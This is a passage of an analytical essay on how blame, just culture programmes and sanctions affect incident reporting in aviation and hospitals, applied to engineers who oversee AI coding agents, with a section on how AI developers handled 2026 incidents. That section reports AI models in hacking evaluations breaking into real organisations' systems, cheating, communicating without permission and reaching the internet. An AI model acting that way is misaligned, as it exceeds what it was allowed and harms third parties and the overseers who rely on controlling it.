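None of these accounts gives yearly totals, and the 50% figure may have a single origin, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also differ on whether the fall began with the charges or the convictions. Still, blame is a likely cause of the fall. The punishment was tiny and later disappeared, which suggests that controllers were reacting to the prosecution itself. They may have withheld reports out of fear or in protest at how their colleagues had been treated. The near miss and the safety improvements that followed could have reduced the number of incidents, but probably not by half.

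The Netherlands has since restricted prosecutions. Prosecutors generally pursue only intentional or grossly negligent conduct, and need a judge's permission to obtain a company's internal safety investigation after a compulsory report. LVNL says there have been no prosecutions in civil commercial aviation for more than ten years and that reporting is now excellent. It doesn't say how many reports it receives, and it made these claims while nominating its own arrangements as an example for others to follow.

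### Confessions in place of explanations

People who fear punishment sometimes report readily but say very little, which is another effect of blame that counting reports can miss. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed an unnamed organisation for two years. About 400 of its 1,400 staff were front-line operators in safety-critical work. At first, operators had to report their mistakes to a manager, who usually responded with a reminder, a reprimand or retraining. About six months into the study, the organisation let them report confidentially to a safety team of their peers.

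Under the old system, operators confessed quickly and gave as little detail as possible, because they knew that other people would probably report them if they didn't report themselves. The manager could then close the case without looking for a deeper cause. One operator admitted not telling the truth about an incident, and said the manager had encouraged this by assuming a single cause that happened to suit the staff. Another memo from this period recorded that the organisation had dismissed a trainee after an incident.

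After the change, the number of reports rose and investigations identified more causes. But operators said they were more willing to report mainly because they could "make a difference", not because they no longer feared punishment. Confidentiality may still have let them make a difference by allowing them to give honest accounts, which are more useful than confessions.

The study is better at describing how blame shapes reports than at measuring its effect. Dekker and Laursen worked closely with the new safety team, which gave them a detailed view but also an interest in its success. They don't say how many people they interviewed or how much reporting increased, and they had no comparison organisation. The operators' explanation of their motives could also be wrong, because it is more flattering to say they want to improve safety than to say they used to be scared.

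People overseeing AI could make the same kind of confession. An engineer who approved a destructive script could write "I should have read it more carefully", accept a reminder and return to work. The manager would have a completed report on file but might never learn that the agent's interface showed the script's name without its contents.

### When the employer can find out anyway

People who fear blame stay silent only if they expect the incident to go undetected. One controller told Vijayan that in the early 1990s, staff involved in a serious incident would say nothing for 30 days, because after that the employer recycled the radar and voice recordings. They called themselves the "30-day club". Aircraft now transmit so much data that, according to another worker, "we might as well report it". A third said controllers were probably more afraid of not reporting than of reporting, because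 the law requires them to report.

Vijayan compared five aviation workers with 15 people who worked with infectious material in biomedical laboratories. Twelve of the 15 said staff at their laboratory reported only serious incidents. One laboratory worker described a colleague who had skipped the required goggles and got drops in their eyes when vials of HIV samples burst. The colleague hesitated to tell even the supervisor for fear of a scolding, and agreed to report the accident only after much persuasion. Others said incidents went unreported because of paperwork, the stigma of seeming clumsy, or the safety department's habit of answering each report with a new rule.

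These interviews suggest that fear can outweigh even a threat to one's own health, but they can't show that aviation has solved the problem. Vijayan recruited all 20 interviewees from personal contacts. The laboratory workers were asked whether they feared reporting, while the aviation workers were asked how their industry encouraged it, which probably exaggerated the contrast between the two groups.

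In a survey by Norman with about 400 responses, and in follow-up interviews, American aviation mechanics and air traffic controllers described reporting programmes that were punitive or seemed so. After adjusting for the size of each profession, Norman estimates that controllers under-report by about 50% and mechanics by about 96%, presumably relative to pilots. These estimates are rough because pilots may encounter more that is worth reporting. Controllers were more willing to report than their poor opinion of the system's fairness would suggest, so fairness isn't the only influence on reporting.

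Coding agents keep logs, which should make it harder for engineers to hide an incident. But a log records only that someone clicked "approve", not that the request looked identical to one the engineer had safely approved the day before. Monitoring could therefore produce more reports without making them more honest or detailed, as happened in the organisation that Dekker and Laursen studied.

### Why more reports don't prove greater safety

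The number of incident reports depends on how many incidents occur and what share of them people report. The table shows invented data over four months for a team that supervises a coding agent.

| Month | Near misses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone is blamed | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| After a reprimand | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| After the agent improves | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| After the agent improves and staff feel safer | 50 | 80% | 40 |

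A manager who sees only the last column can't tell whether the total fell to 20 because there were fewer incidents or because people were afraid to report them, and might think nothing has changed when both the agent and the team have improved. For the same reason, the yearly totals from Pennsylvania's hospitals couldn't show how the Vaught conviction affected reporting. The share of incidents that people report is usually unknown. A Eurocontrol official told FlightGlobal that for every incident a controller reported, probably more than ten went unreported, but this was an opinion, not a measurement.

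Reported near misses may also be a poor guide to where accidents will happen. The FAA's study of 1968 found that most of the hazardous near-collisions reported had occurred in busy airspace near large airports. The accident investigation board then examined that year's 38 collisions and found that most had happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Pilots at quiet airports may have had fewer near-collisions but less help avoiding a collision. They may also have passed close to other planes without seeing them. Moore notes that 1985 had the second-lowest number of mid-air collisions in 20 years, even though reports of near-collisions were rising.

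Reports are still useful for finding particular problems. Danish analysts found that most reports of private aircraft entering runways without permission came from one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority ran a campaign on the problem in late 2002. Christensen's figures show 23 such reports in 2002, 52 in 2003 and 9 in 2006. The total number of reports to the authority did not fall sharply in the same period, so the drop after 2003 probably reflects safer flying, although private pilots may have become less willing to report this mistake.

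Checking reports against another record is a more reliable way to find out whether people are withholding reports. One regulator told Vijayan that when inspectors visit an air traffic control unit, they compare the number of reports its safety manager has received with the number in the national database. A company with a coding agent could similarly take a sample of dangerous requests from the agent's logs and count how many the engineers had reported. It could repeat the check after a reprimand to see whether the share had fallen. Totals collected under laws that require people to report AI incidents will need the same kind of check.

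### Why missing feedback silences people

Filing a report takes time and seldom directly benefits the person who files it. Removing the threat of punishment makes reporting less risky, but engineers still have little reason to report if they expect nothing to change.

Hearing nothing back after filing a report strongly discouraged people in all four professions Norman studied. Some had memorised the automated reply. One controller reviewed the recordings of an incident before filing because they didn't trust the review committee to share its findings. Silence bothered people much less when they thought their organisation treated mistakes fairly. Trust may make up for poor feedback, or trusted organisations may be better at following up.

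Feedback is convincing only if reports lead to changes. In the first quarter of the NASA system, staff sent out 130 bulletins warning of possible hazards. According to Billings, they received 108 responses, and action was under way on 70. Later bulletins prompted one major airport to resurface a runway that was slippery when wet and others to improve their markings. A pilot who had complained about the runway could see the result without being told about it.

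Collecting more information achieves little if nobody acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. Flying's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* reports more than 15,000 near misses there between commercial aircraft and helicopters from October 2021 to December 2024. In Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025), the transportation secretary says someone paying attention would have seen the problem. The data already existed, so fear of reporting can't have been the main obstacle to fixing it.

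An organisation can easily mistake this kind of failure for a culture of blame. If engineers stop reporting a coding agent's errors because nobody fixed the ones they reported last month, a manager might announce an amnesty instead of getting those errors fixed. Asking the engineers why they stopped would help, provided they aren't afraid of the person asking.

### When users take the blame for software errors

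Blame can also hide faults even when people report them, because an organisation that assumes the user is at fault has no reason to examine the software. The UK's Post Office did this for years with Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu and introduced from 1999. When Horizon showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible and demanded repayment. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with the system.

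Many subpostmasters had called the helpline, and some recall being told that nobody else was having the same trouble. Each complaint then looked like one person's carelessness or theft, although together the complaints might have pointed to a fault in the Horizon software. Others covered shortfalls with their own money, or signed accounts they knew were wrong so they could keep trading. This made the branch's books appear to balance and removed the evidence of the error. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned most of the convictions.

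Users' fear was only part of the reason the faults stayed hidden. Some of Fujitsu's engineers knew about errors in the software and kept a log of them. The Post Office also had a financial and legal interest in defending Horizon, and might have ignored good evidence even if it had never prosecuted anyone. But the prosecutions gave it another reason to deny the faults, since admitting them would have cast doubt on earlier convictions. A company that has disciplined an engineer for an AI agent's mistake faces a milder version of this problem if the agent turns out to have misled the engineer.

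Even users who don't fear blame can report only the faults they notice. In 2016, Adam Wright and colleagues described a faulty alert at a Boston hospital that was supposed to recommend thyroid tests for patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. In 2009 someone changed the drug's internal code without updating the alert, which then stopped appearing for many of these patients. Nobody discovered the fault until 2013. Doctors may complain about a false warning, but when no warning appears, they will usually assume nothing is wrong. An AI system could likewise stop flagging a certain kind of danger, and its developers would have to test it to find out, even if its overseers felt safe reporting problems.

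## Whether just culture programmes work, and the case for sanctions

Protecting people from punishment seems to have helped aviation authorities learn about near misses, but an organisation that never punishes anyone must keep working with reckless people. A just culture programme is meant to keep people reporting their honest mistakes while still allowing punishment for recklessness. Most of the evidence on these programmes comes from hospitals, which have adopted them widely. It deals with blame more directly than the laboratory research on accountability, but much of it relies on what staff say about themselves.

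### How a programme sorts conduct

After an incident, managers who follow a just culture programme try to find out what the person chose to do, and why, before deciding how to respond. *From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a course that teaches three categories: human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. The table applies them to the engineer who approved the destructive script.

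| Category | What the engineer did | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Read the script but misjudged what it would delete | Support, and a search for whatever made the mistake easy |
| Risky habit | Had stopped reading cleanup scripts because they were always harmless | Coaching, and a change to whatever encouraged the shortcut |
| Recklessness | Saw that the script would delete live records and approved it to finish early | Discipline |

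Risky habits are the hardest to judge. In Cheney's *Avoid Punitive Approach to Your Safety Event Reporting*, Robin Hemphill, the chief quality and safety officer at VCU Health in Virginia, gives the example of a nurse who skips the barcode scanner when giving a drug. Skipping it may be sensible if the scanner is unreliable and management has ignored complaints about it, but is unacceptable if the scanner works and the nurse feels too skilled to need it. Hemphill would also look at the nurse's record, because someone who makes the same error every week may need a different job, even if each error was honest.

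Many programmes also ask whether a comparable colleague would have done the same. This test suits the engineer who misread the script, but it works less well for habits. If a whole team gradually adopts a dangerous shortcut, every member passes the test, and although it would be unfair to discipline one of them, the danger remains.

Managers are also supposed to ignore how badly things turned out. David Marx, who founded a company that sells just culture training, says in ECRI's *Analysis of punitive workplace cultures across industries signals improvements are still needed* that managers should judge people's choices, "not the triumph or tragedy those choices produce". But hardly any manager would investigate an engineer who approved a script without reading it if the script turned out to be harmless. If it deleted a database, a manager who knew that would find it hard to judge the approval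 by what the engineer knew at the time.

### Who draws the line

James Reason's definition of just culture, which Cooper (2023) quotes in *Just cultures*, requires people to be clear about the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Sidney Dekker objects that who draws the line matters more. The person who later judges conduct reckless is often a manager who chose the equipment or set the workload. Amazon, for example, itself judged that its outage was "user error". *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* adds that professions disagree about what conduct is acceptable, so the verdict may depend on who sits on the panel.

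*Restorative Just Culture*, an article Dekker co-wrote, also argues that the usual flow charts for deciding culpability typically lead to warnings and suspensions, and that "being just cultured" can harm staff and their organisation.

An organisation still needs some line. It has to respond to a nurse who comes to work drunk, and without a published rule the decision would depend even more on who was making it. Dekker's objection is therefore stronger as an argument about procedure than as an argument against having a line. It supports giving the decision to people with no stake in it, including some who do the same job, and letting the accused person challenge the result. But even an impartial panel will usually know how the incident ended.

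Restorative approaches start with the harm rather than the conduct. The *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (2024) asks who has been hurt and what they need, and it considers the practitioner, the organisation and the wider community as well as the direct victims. In an interview for the Clinical Excellence Commission, Kathryn Turner, a psychiatrist who helped develop one such programme in Australia, also asks whose responsibility it is to meet those needs.

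After the database incident, customers would need to know which records were gone and whether they could get them back. The engineer might need a break from approving requests and a chance to explain that the interface hid the script's contents. The company would have to fix the interface, and the engineer might help reconstruct the records and explain the approval to the people affected. Some engineers might find this form of accountability harder than a written warning.

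The restorative approach has more trouble with victims who want punishment. A bereaved family may say they need the nurse's licence revoked, and a restorative process can't meet that need without imposing the kind of sanction it was meant to replace. It may still help in other ways, as *Humanizing harm* reports tentative evidence that most people find it validating to choose how, and to whom, they tell their story.

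### The nurse survey, and why it can't show cause

The most direct evidence linking just culture to defensive practice comes from *Changes in Nursing Practice Among Clinical Nurses After Experiencing a Patient Safety Incident* (Kim, Jeong and Jeong, 2025), a survey of 461 South Korean nurses who had been involved in a safety incident in the previous six months. The nurses rated how fairly and openly their hospital handled incidents, how distressed they had been, how they had coped and how their practice had changed. Those who rated their hospital higher reported fewer defensive changes (r = −0.26) and more constructive ones (r = 0.29). Both correlations are modest, and the hospital ratings account for about 7% of the variation in defensive changes.

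Kim and colleagues then fitted a path model, a set of equations in which the researchers decide in advance which variables affect which. In their model, just culture reduces distress, distress leads nurses to cope by avoidance, and both distress and avoidance increase defensive changes. Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives the estimated effect of just culture:

Through distress alone: −0.54 × 0.44 = −0.24

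Through distress and then avoidance: −0.54 × 0.46 × 0.41 = −0.10

Kim and colleagues conclude that just culture reduces defensive practice, but they assume the direction of each effect and can't test it with their data. The problem is easiest to see with three of the variables. If just culture affects defensive change only by reducing distress, its correlation with defensive change should equal its correlation with distress (−0.40) multiplied by the correlation between distress and defensive change (0.68), which is −0.27. The actual correlation is −0.26, so this explanation fits very well.

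Two rival explanations also predict −0.27. Defensiveness may distress nurses, which may then lead them to see their hospital as less fair. Or the incident itself may cause the distress, which separately makes nurses more defensive and leads them to see the hospital as less fair. All three explanations fit equally well, and the nurses answered only once, so their answers don't show which change came first.

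Incident severity might also explain part of the pattern, since a patient's death is likely to bring both more distress and a harsher response than a near miss. Kim and colleagues didn't separate incidents by severity. Their scales also overlap, because the researchers describe thoughts of leaving the profession as a defensive change, and the distress questionnaire also covers wanting to leave.

According to the abstract, defensive changes increased "without the just culture", but the figure behind this statement (0.19) measures only the path from distress through avoidance to defensive change. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without a just culture, and it didn't examine what happens when a hospital starts a programme. It measured whether nurses thought their hospital was fair, which is close to whether they felt blamed. The result is consistent with the link between feeling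 judged and defensive change among the trainees surveyed by Wu and colleagues.

### What happens when hospitals adopt a programme

*An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018), the broadest study of adoption, combined a survey of 270 US hospitals with public quality ratings and data on staff attitudes. Just culture was in place at 211 of the hospitals, but Edwards found no improvement in how punitively hospitals responded to error, and no association between adoption and quality. More than half of the hospitals still reported a positive impact, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*. Physician's Weekly (2018) adds that the 33 hospitals with the most enthusiastic reports had a somewhat better process for reviewing clinicians' work, though well-run hospitals may be good at both just culture and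 reviews.

Three limitations weaken this null result. Only 59 hospitals had not adopted just culture, quality ratings depend on much besides how a hospital responds to mistakes, and a hospital could say it had adopted just culture after doing little more than writing a policy.

A just culture policy may barely reach staff. Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023) interviewed 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers connected with one hospital trust in England for *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?* National guidance had promoted just culture, but only three of the 20 had heard the term, and two senior doctors who led incident investigations were among those who had not. Tasker and colleagues think the guidance could also cause confusion because it draws on both Reason's theory and Dekker's.

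The label "just culture" may not matter much, since interviewees said that many of its features were already present. But junior doctors still worried about becoming scapegoats. One recently qualified doctor, asked about facing an investigation in an unfamiliar department, spoke of "thinking of different ways to have my back there". Four interviewees mentioned Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor convicted of manslaughter after a child's death. A hospital can't remove a fear of prosecution by improving its own investigations. The interviewees were volunteers at a single trust, so these fears may be less common elsewhere.

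Blame can also come from colleagues. Researchers at VCU Health examined more than 500 safety reports from early 2019 and judged that 25% had punitive wording, according to Cheney. An employee's behaviour was the focus of 38% of the punitive reports and 2% of the non-punitive ones, while equipment was the focus of 4% and 19% respectively. The researchers concluded that non-punitive wording is better for identifying what contributed to a problem. That may be true, but the wording may also follow from the event, because a report about a careless colleague will naturally sound more punitive than one about a broken pump.

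National surveys suggest slow improvement at best. In the US government's survey of hospital staff, the share of favourable answers about the response to error rose from 45% in 2016 to 47% in 2018. ECRI, a nonprofit that owns Marx's company, reports that 60% of healthcare workers see a non-punitive response. The government revised its questionnaire between these dates, which could account for some of the increase. ECRI also ranks aviation among the most punitive of 12 industries and healthcare among the least. If its measure is sound, aviation's good safety record can't be due simply to a mild response to error.

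Before-and-after studies give more favourable results. Badran and colleagues ran eight training sessions for 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital and surveyed 400 staff nurses. The staff nurses' average score for staying silent about problems fell from 31.8 to 19.7, on a scale from 9 to 45, and they said they reported errors more often. But the study had no comparison group and didn't count actual error reports. The head nurses had just taken a course on encouraging people to speak up, so the staff nurses may have known which answers were welcome. The breakdown of head nurses by level of knowledge also adds up to 50 people, not 70.

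*Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences and quality* (Turner, Sveticic and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known evaluation of a restorative programme. It comes from an Australian mental health service, and Dekker is a co-author. After the programme began, the average number of recommendations per incident review rose from 1.9 to 3.9, and the share with a plan for checking whether they were carried out rose from 65% to 96%. Independent auditors still rated 61% of the new recommendations as weak, which leaves about 1.5 stronger ones per incident. This study had no comparison group either, so the service may have improved its reviews for other reasons.

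At Mersey Care, an English mental health trust that took a restorative approach, suspensions and dismissals fell while reports of adverse events rose, according to *The last resort*. The fall in suspensions suggests that managers changed what they did, whereas many hospitals may have changed only their policies. It doesn't show that patients became safer.

*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 recent studies of how organisations treat staff after an incident. Forty measured distress or recovery, but none followed staff over time to see whether they reported incidents or spoke up. One of the few studies that counted harm found that adverse events fell from 50 to 33 after a programme for intensive-care nurses, but the programme also changed how nurses reported these events.

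Cooper searched for evidence that just culture increases reporting or reduces harm and found none. The aviation evidence gives some reason to expect more reports when people feel protected, so Cooper's description of the idea as "blind faith" is too harsh. But researchers have barely tested whether hospital programmes achieve this, and the studies above did not measure whether staff get better at catching errors. A just culture programme for overseers of AI is therefore reasonable to try, though there is little direct evidence that it would work.

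### The case for sanctions

The threat of punishment can deter choices that make a misreading of code likely, such as watching television during a review or telling an agent to stop asking for permission. It can't deter the misreading, because nobody decides to misread. The safety driver in Tempe, for example, could have chosen to put the phone away. Punishing such a choice also shows others that the rule is serious, which a memo may not do.

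Sanctions can also be a matter of fairness to victims. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, point out that besides deterring negligence, malpractice law compensates people, makes those who caused harm answer to those they harmed, and gives patients a way to challenge powerful institutions. A lawsuit can also reveal facts that a hospital would prefer to keep private. A parent whose child died because a doctor knowingly ignored a warning may reasonably want the doctor punished, whether or not this makes other doctors safer.

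This argument depends on the person deserving the sanction, so it is strong for recklessness but weak for honest error. It also doesn't always require punishing an individual. A hospital can instead pay compensation, publish what happened and apologise.

The third argument is that some people are dangerous in their jobs, and removing them protects others even if it deters nobody. Cooper cites an estimate that 2–3% of doctors account for up to half of malpractice suits. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that about 31% of US doctors have faced a suit at some point. At that rate, if all doctors had the same risk, the 3% with the most suits would have about 18% of the total by chance. Half is far more than that, so doctors' risks must differ, although part of the difference comes from some specialties attracting more lawsuits.

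Just culture programmes allow employers to remove people from their roles, as Hemphill's advice about repeated errors shows. An employer can move an engineer who keeps missing dangerous requests to more suitable work without blaming them. But a manager who treats every error as the system's fault may leave that engineer in place for too long.

### Whether liability makes hospitals safer

If the threat of sanctions improves care, hospitals should be safer where doctors face more legal risk. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies, and most found no association between greater legal risk and safer care. Of the 12 that used measures such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, five found an association in at least some analyses.

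Sage and Underhill find the review convincing but give reasons it could miss a real effect. In 21 of the studies, the measure of legal risk included the number or cost of claims, or the price of insurance. Bad care leads to more claims, so if claims also improve care, the two effects could cancel out. Doctors' sense of legal risk is also only loosely related to the law, so a change in the law may not alter what they do. *Defensive Medicine* reports that 68% of doctors in the five US states with the highest malpractice risk say they practise defensively, compared with 64% in the five with the lowest.

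Small studies can also miss effects on rare events, as the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) notes in discussing this research. Suppose a complication affects one patient in 1,000, and weaker liability increases that rate by 12%. A simple comparison would need more than a million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, had enough data to look for effects of this size. Between 2003 and 2005, five US states capped patients' compensation for pain and suffering. They compared the change in preventable injuries in those states with the change in states without a new cap, to cancel out any nationwide trend. Injuries rose by 10–15% relative to 26 comparison states, according to Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, which reviewed an earlier draft. The increase was gradual,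 and deaths did not rise.

The result is surprising because insurance usually pays the damages and, according to Jotwell, only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that some other change in the five states might explain the increase. Courtemanche and Garuccio, who reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reforms, treat this one as an exception and conclude that limits on compensation generally don't harm patients. A hospital association funded their work, and they warn that some of the null results may reflect imprecise estimates.

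They also describe studies of the US military, where active-duty patients treated on a base can't sue their doctors. These doctors order fewer diagnostic procedures, and a study of births found no evidence that this immunity affected outcomes. These findings suggest that some of the testing elsewhere is defensive and does little good.

How the law changes may matter as much as how severe it is. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* found some evidence that care improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no evidence that it got worse when states relaxed the standard. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement occurred in areas where care had been poor. That makes sense if doctors can learn what to do differently from a demanding standard but not from a general fear of lawsuits.

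### How sanctions could both deter and backfire

The nurse survey suggests that people who feel blamed become more defensive, while Zabinski and Black's results suggest that patients get hurt more often when legal pressure falls. Both could be right, because limits on compensation mainly reduce what hospitals and insurers pay. A hospital that expects smaller payouts may spend less on staff or safety checks, so patients could suffer more injuries even as nurses feel less blamed. If so, Zabinski and Black's results support making a company pay when its AI agent causes harm more than they support reprimanding the engineer who approved the agent's request.

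The two findings could also conflict because of how hospitals record injuries. Zabinski and Black used billing records. If hospitals record complications more readily when lawsuits cost less, recorded injuries will rise even if care stays the same. Deaths, which are much harder to leave out of the records, did not increase. But hospitals have financial reasons to record complications accurately regardless of the law, and nobody has shown that recording changed in these states.

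A third possibility is that deterrence and defensiveness depend on different features of the same threat. Sage and Underhill argue that liability improves behaviour only if doctors believe that good care will keep them out of court. People are therefore deterred from carelessness by the risk it adds, but may become defensive because of the risk that remains however careful they are.

Suppose a careful engineer has a 4% chance of a reprimand each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. Being careful lowers the risk by only one percentage point. If managers stop punishing honest mistakes, the chances might fall to 1% and 3%. Being careful would then lower the risk by two points, even though both engineers are less likely to be punished. In that case, a just culture would strengthen deterrence, provided managers can tell an honest mistake from a careless one.

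## How AI developers and deployers can treat overseers after an incident

Managers can tell an honest mistake from a careless one only if they know what the overseer saw, knew and did. Many software companies try to learn this through a blameless postmortem, a written review of an incident's causes that doesn't fault individuals. In 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published long reviews of incidents in their own testing, and laws in Europe and California now cover some AI incidents. None of these addresses how to treat a person who approved a harmful action, so companies have to work out much of the procedure themselves.

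### The blameless postmortem

Engineers at web companies such as Etsy and Google popularised blameless postmortems in the 2010s, borrowing from just culture in aviation and medicine. After an outage, the people involved reconstruct what happened minute by minute, including what they expected each action to do. They list the conditions that contributed and give each repair an owner and a deadline. Reviewers assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had. If an action looks foolish, they keep asking what made it seem reasonable at the time.

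In a blameless review of the deleted customer records, the company might write, "the screen showed the script's name but not its contents, and the engineer approved it after six seconds, as usual for cleanup scripts". Writing only "the engineer failed to read the script" would describe the same lapse but end the inquiry too early. With the fuller description, the company can redesign the screen and ask about the habit of approving cleanup scripts so quickly.

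Unlike just culture, a blameless postmortem has no category for recklessness. If an engineer had been watching a film during the incident, the review could record that nobody was looking at the monitoring screen, but someone else would have to decide on discipline in a separate meeting. Staff may then worry that what they say in the review will be used against them in that meeting.

A review that names nobody can also protect the people with the most power. For example, "the team decided to proceed" could hide the fact that a manager set an impossible deadline. Reviewers can still record which role made each decision and what that person knew, without giving names.

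The evidence for the practice comes mainly from the experience of companies that use it. Dekker and Laursen's study also provides weak evidence that people explain more when they report to peers instead of a manager.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI said about the causes

Both companies measure their models' hacking ability through exercises in test environments, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. In 2026, both disclosed that models had gone beyond those exercises and broken into the systems of real organisations.

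Anthropic first reported three such incidents on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It described them as closer to operational failures, because an outside partner had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet and the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. It concluded that the models had also been misaligned, meaning they behaved in ways their developers didn't intend, because they had discounted evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

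OpenAI's incident was larger. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report shows that staff had seen warning signs well beforehand. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff who investigated advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, the leaders handling the response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was, and testing resumed on 7 July.

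The table shows how the two companies divide the causes.

| Possible cause | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication |
| Configuration | A partner's mistake left internet access open | Weaknesses in the test environment and its supporting software |
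| Staff | No individual faulted in the summary of causes | On-call staff let a test continue after an alert |
| Management | Testing before release hadn't anticipated such behaviour | Leaders didn't grasp the significance of earlier signs; a review of the process continues |

OpenAI refers to the people involved only by role, as a blameless postmortem would, but it doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. They may have had no authority to stop it, or may have seen dozens of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether the staff's advice was reasonable, and other companies can't learn how to avoid the same decision. The report concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

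Outside investigators didn't fill this gap. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one contractor from another research group. They studied the models' behaviour and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, after staff had decided not to stop the test. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic says its employees may share confidential information with the investigators, so METR could examine human decisions if it chooses to.

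Some critics blame OpenAI's management. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in an interview summarised by the AI Now Institute that the company neglected basic engineering practices, and that describing the models as having intentions is "a convenient framing" that lets it avoid responsibility. If that is right, a model can be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the company that built it as a human operator can for a machine. But a company can both neglect basic precautions and train a model that behaves badly. Anthropic says it did both in its own incidents, which it believes proper isolation would have prevented.

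*New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) describes a separate September report that attributed the Hugging Face incident to human error. The phrase is as ambiguous as Amazon's "user error". It could refer to the on-call staff, the people who built the test environment or the executives who set the schedule, and the fix would be different for each.

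Later that month, the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. If the account is accurate, the on-call staff in June may have been working under the same pressure, and blaming them would overlook the executives it came from.

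Both companies changed their explanations within about two months. OpenAI also first treated its incident mainly as a security problem, then later attributed it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The new explanations added causes but did not clear anyone of blame, since the configuration mistakes were still real. But a manager who had disciplined someone in the first week would have known only part of what went wrong.

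Companies can also stay silent for the same reasons as individuals. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in 2026 and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Engineers whose employer keeps quiet about its own failures have little reason to believe that it wants them to report their own mistakes.

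### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. Deployers must also tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

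Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, the obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay covers Articles 14 and 26, but it is less clear whether it covers Article 73, which is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from August 2026. Companies must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

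Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. European rules may not have required a report either, because the model that carried out most of the break-in was internal, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

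SB 53 also protects whistleblowers among employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They can sue an employer that retaliates against them and recover damages and legal fees (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). The EU's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

None of this gives much protection to an overseer who reports their own mistake. Whistleblower laws forbid punishing people for reporting, but the employer can still punish the mistake the report reveals. An honest misjudgement also isn't usually a breach of the Act or a catastrophic danger. The engineer who approved the destructive script would probably fall outside both laws, because an ordinary coding agent is not normally a high-risk system and the engineer doesn't work for a developer of frontier models.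 Neither law bars prosecutions based on a person's own report, as Denmark's aviation law did.

Article 26 may still help some overseers indirectly. Once it applies, a reviewer of a high-risk system who lacked training or the authority to refuse can argue that the employer failed in its duty. For other overseers, protection depends mainly on employment law and what the company has promised.

### An invented incident: preserving the record

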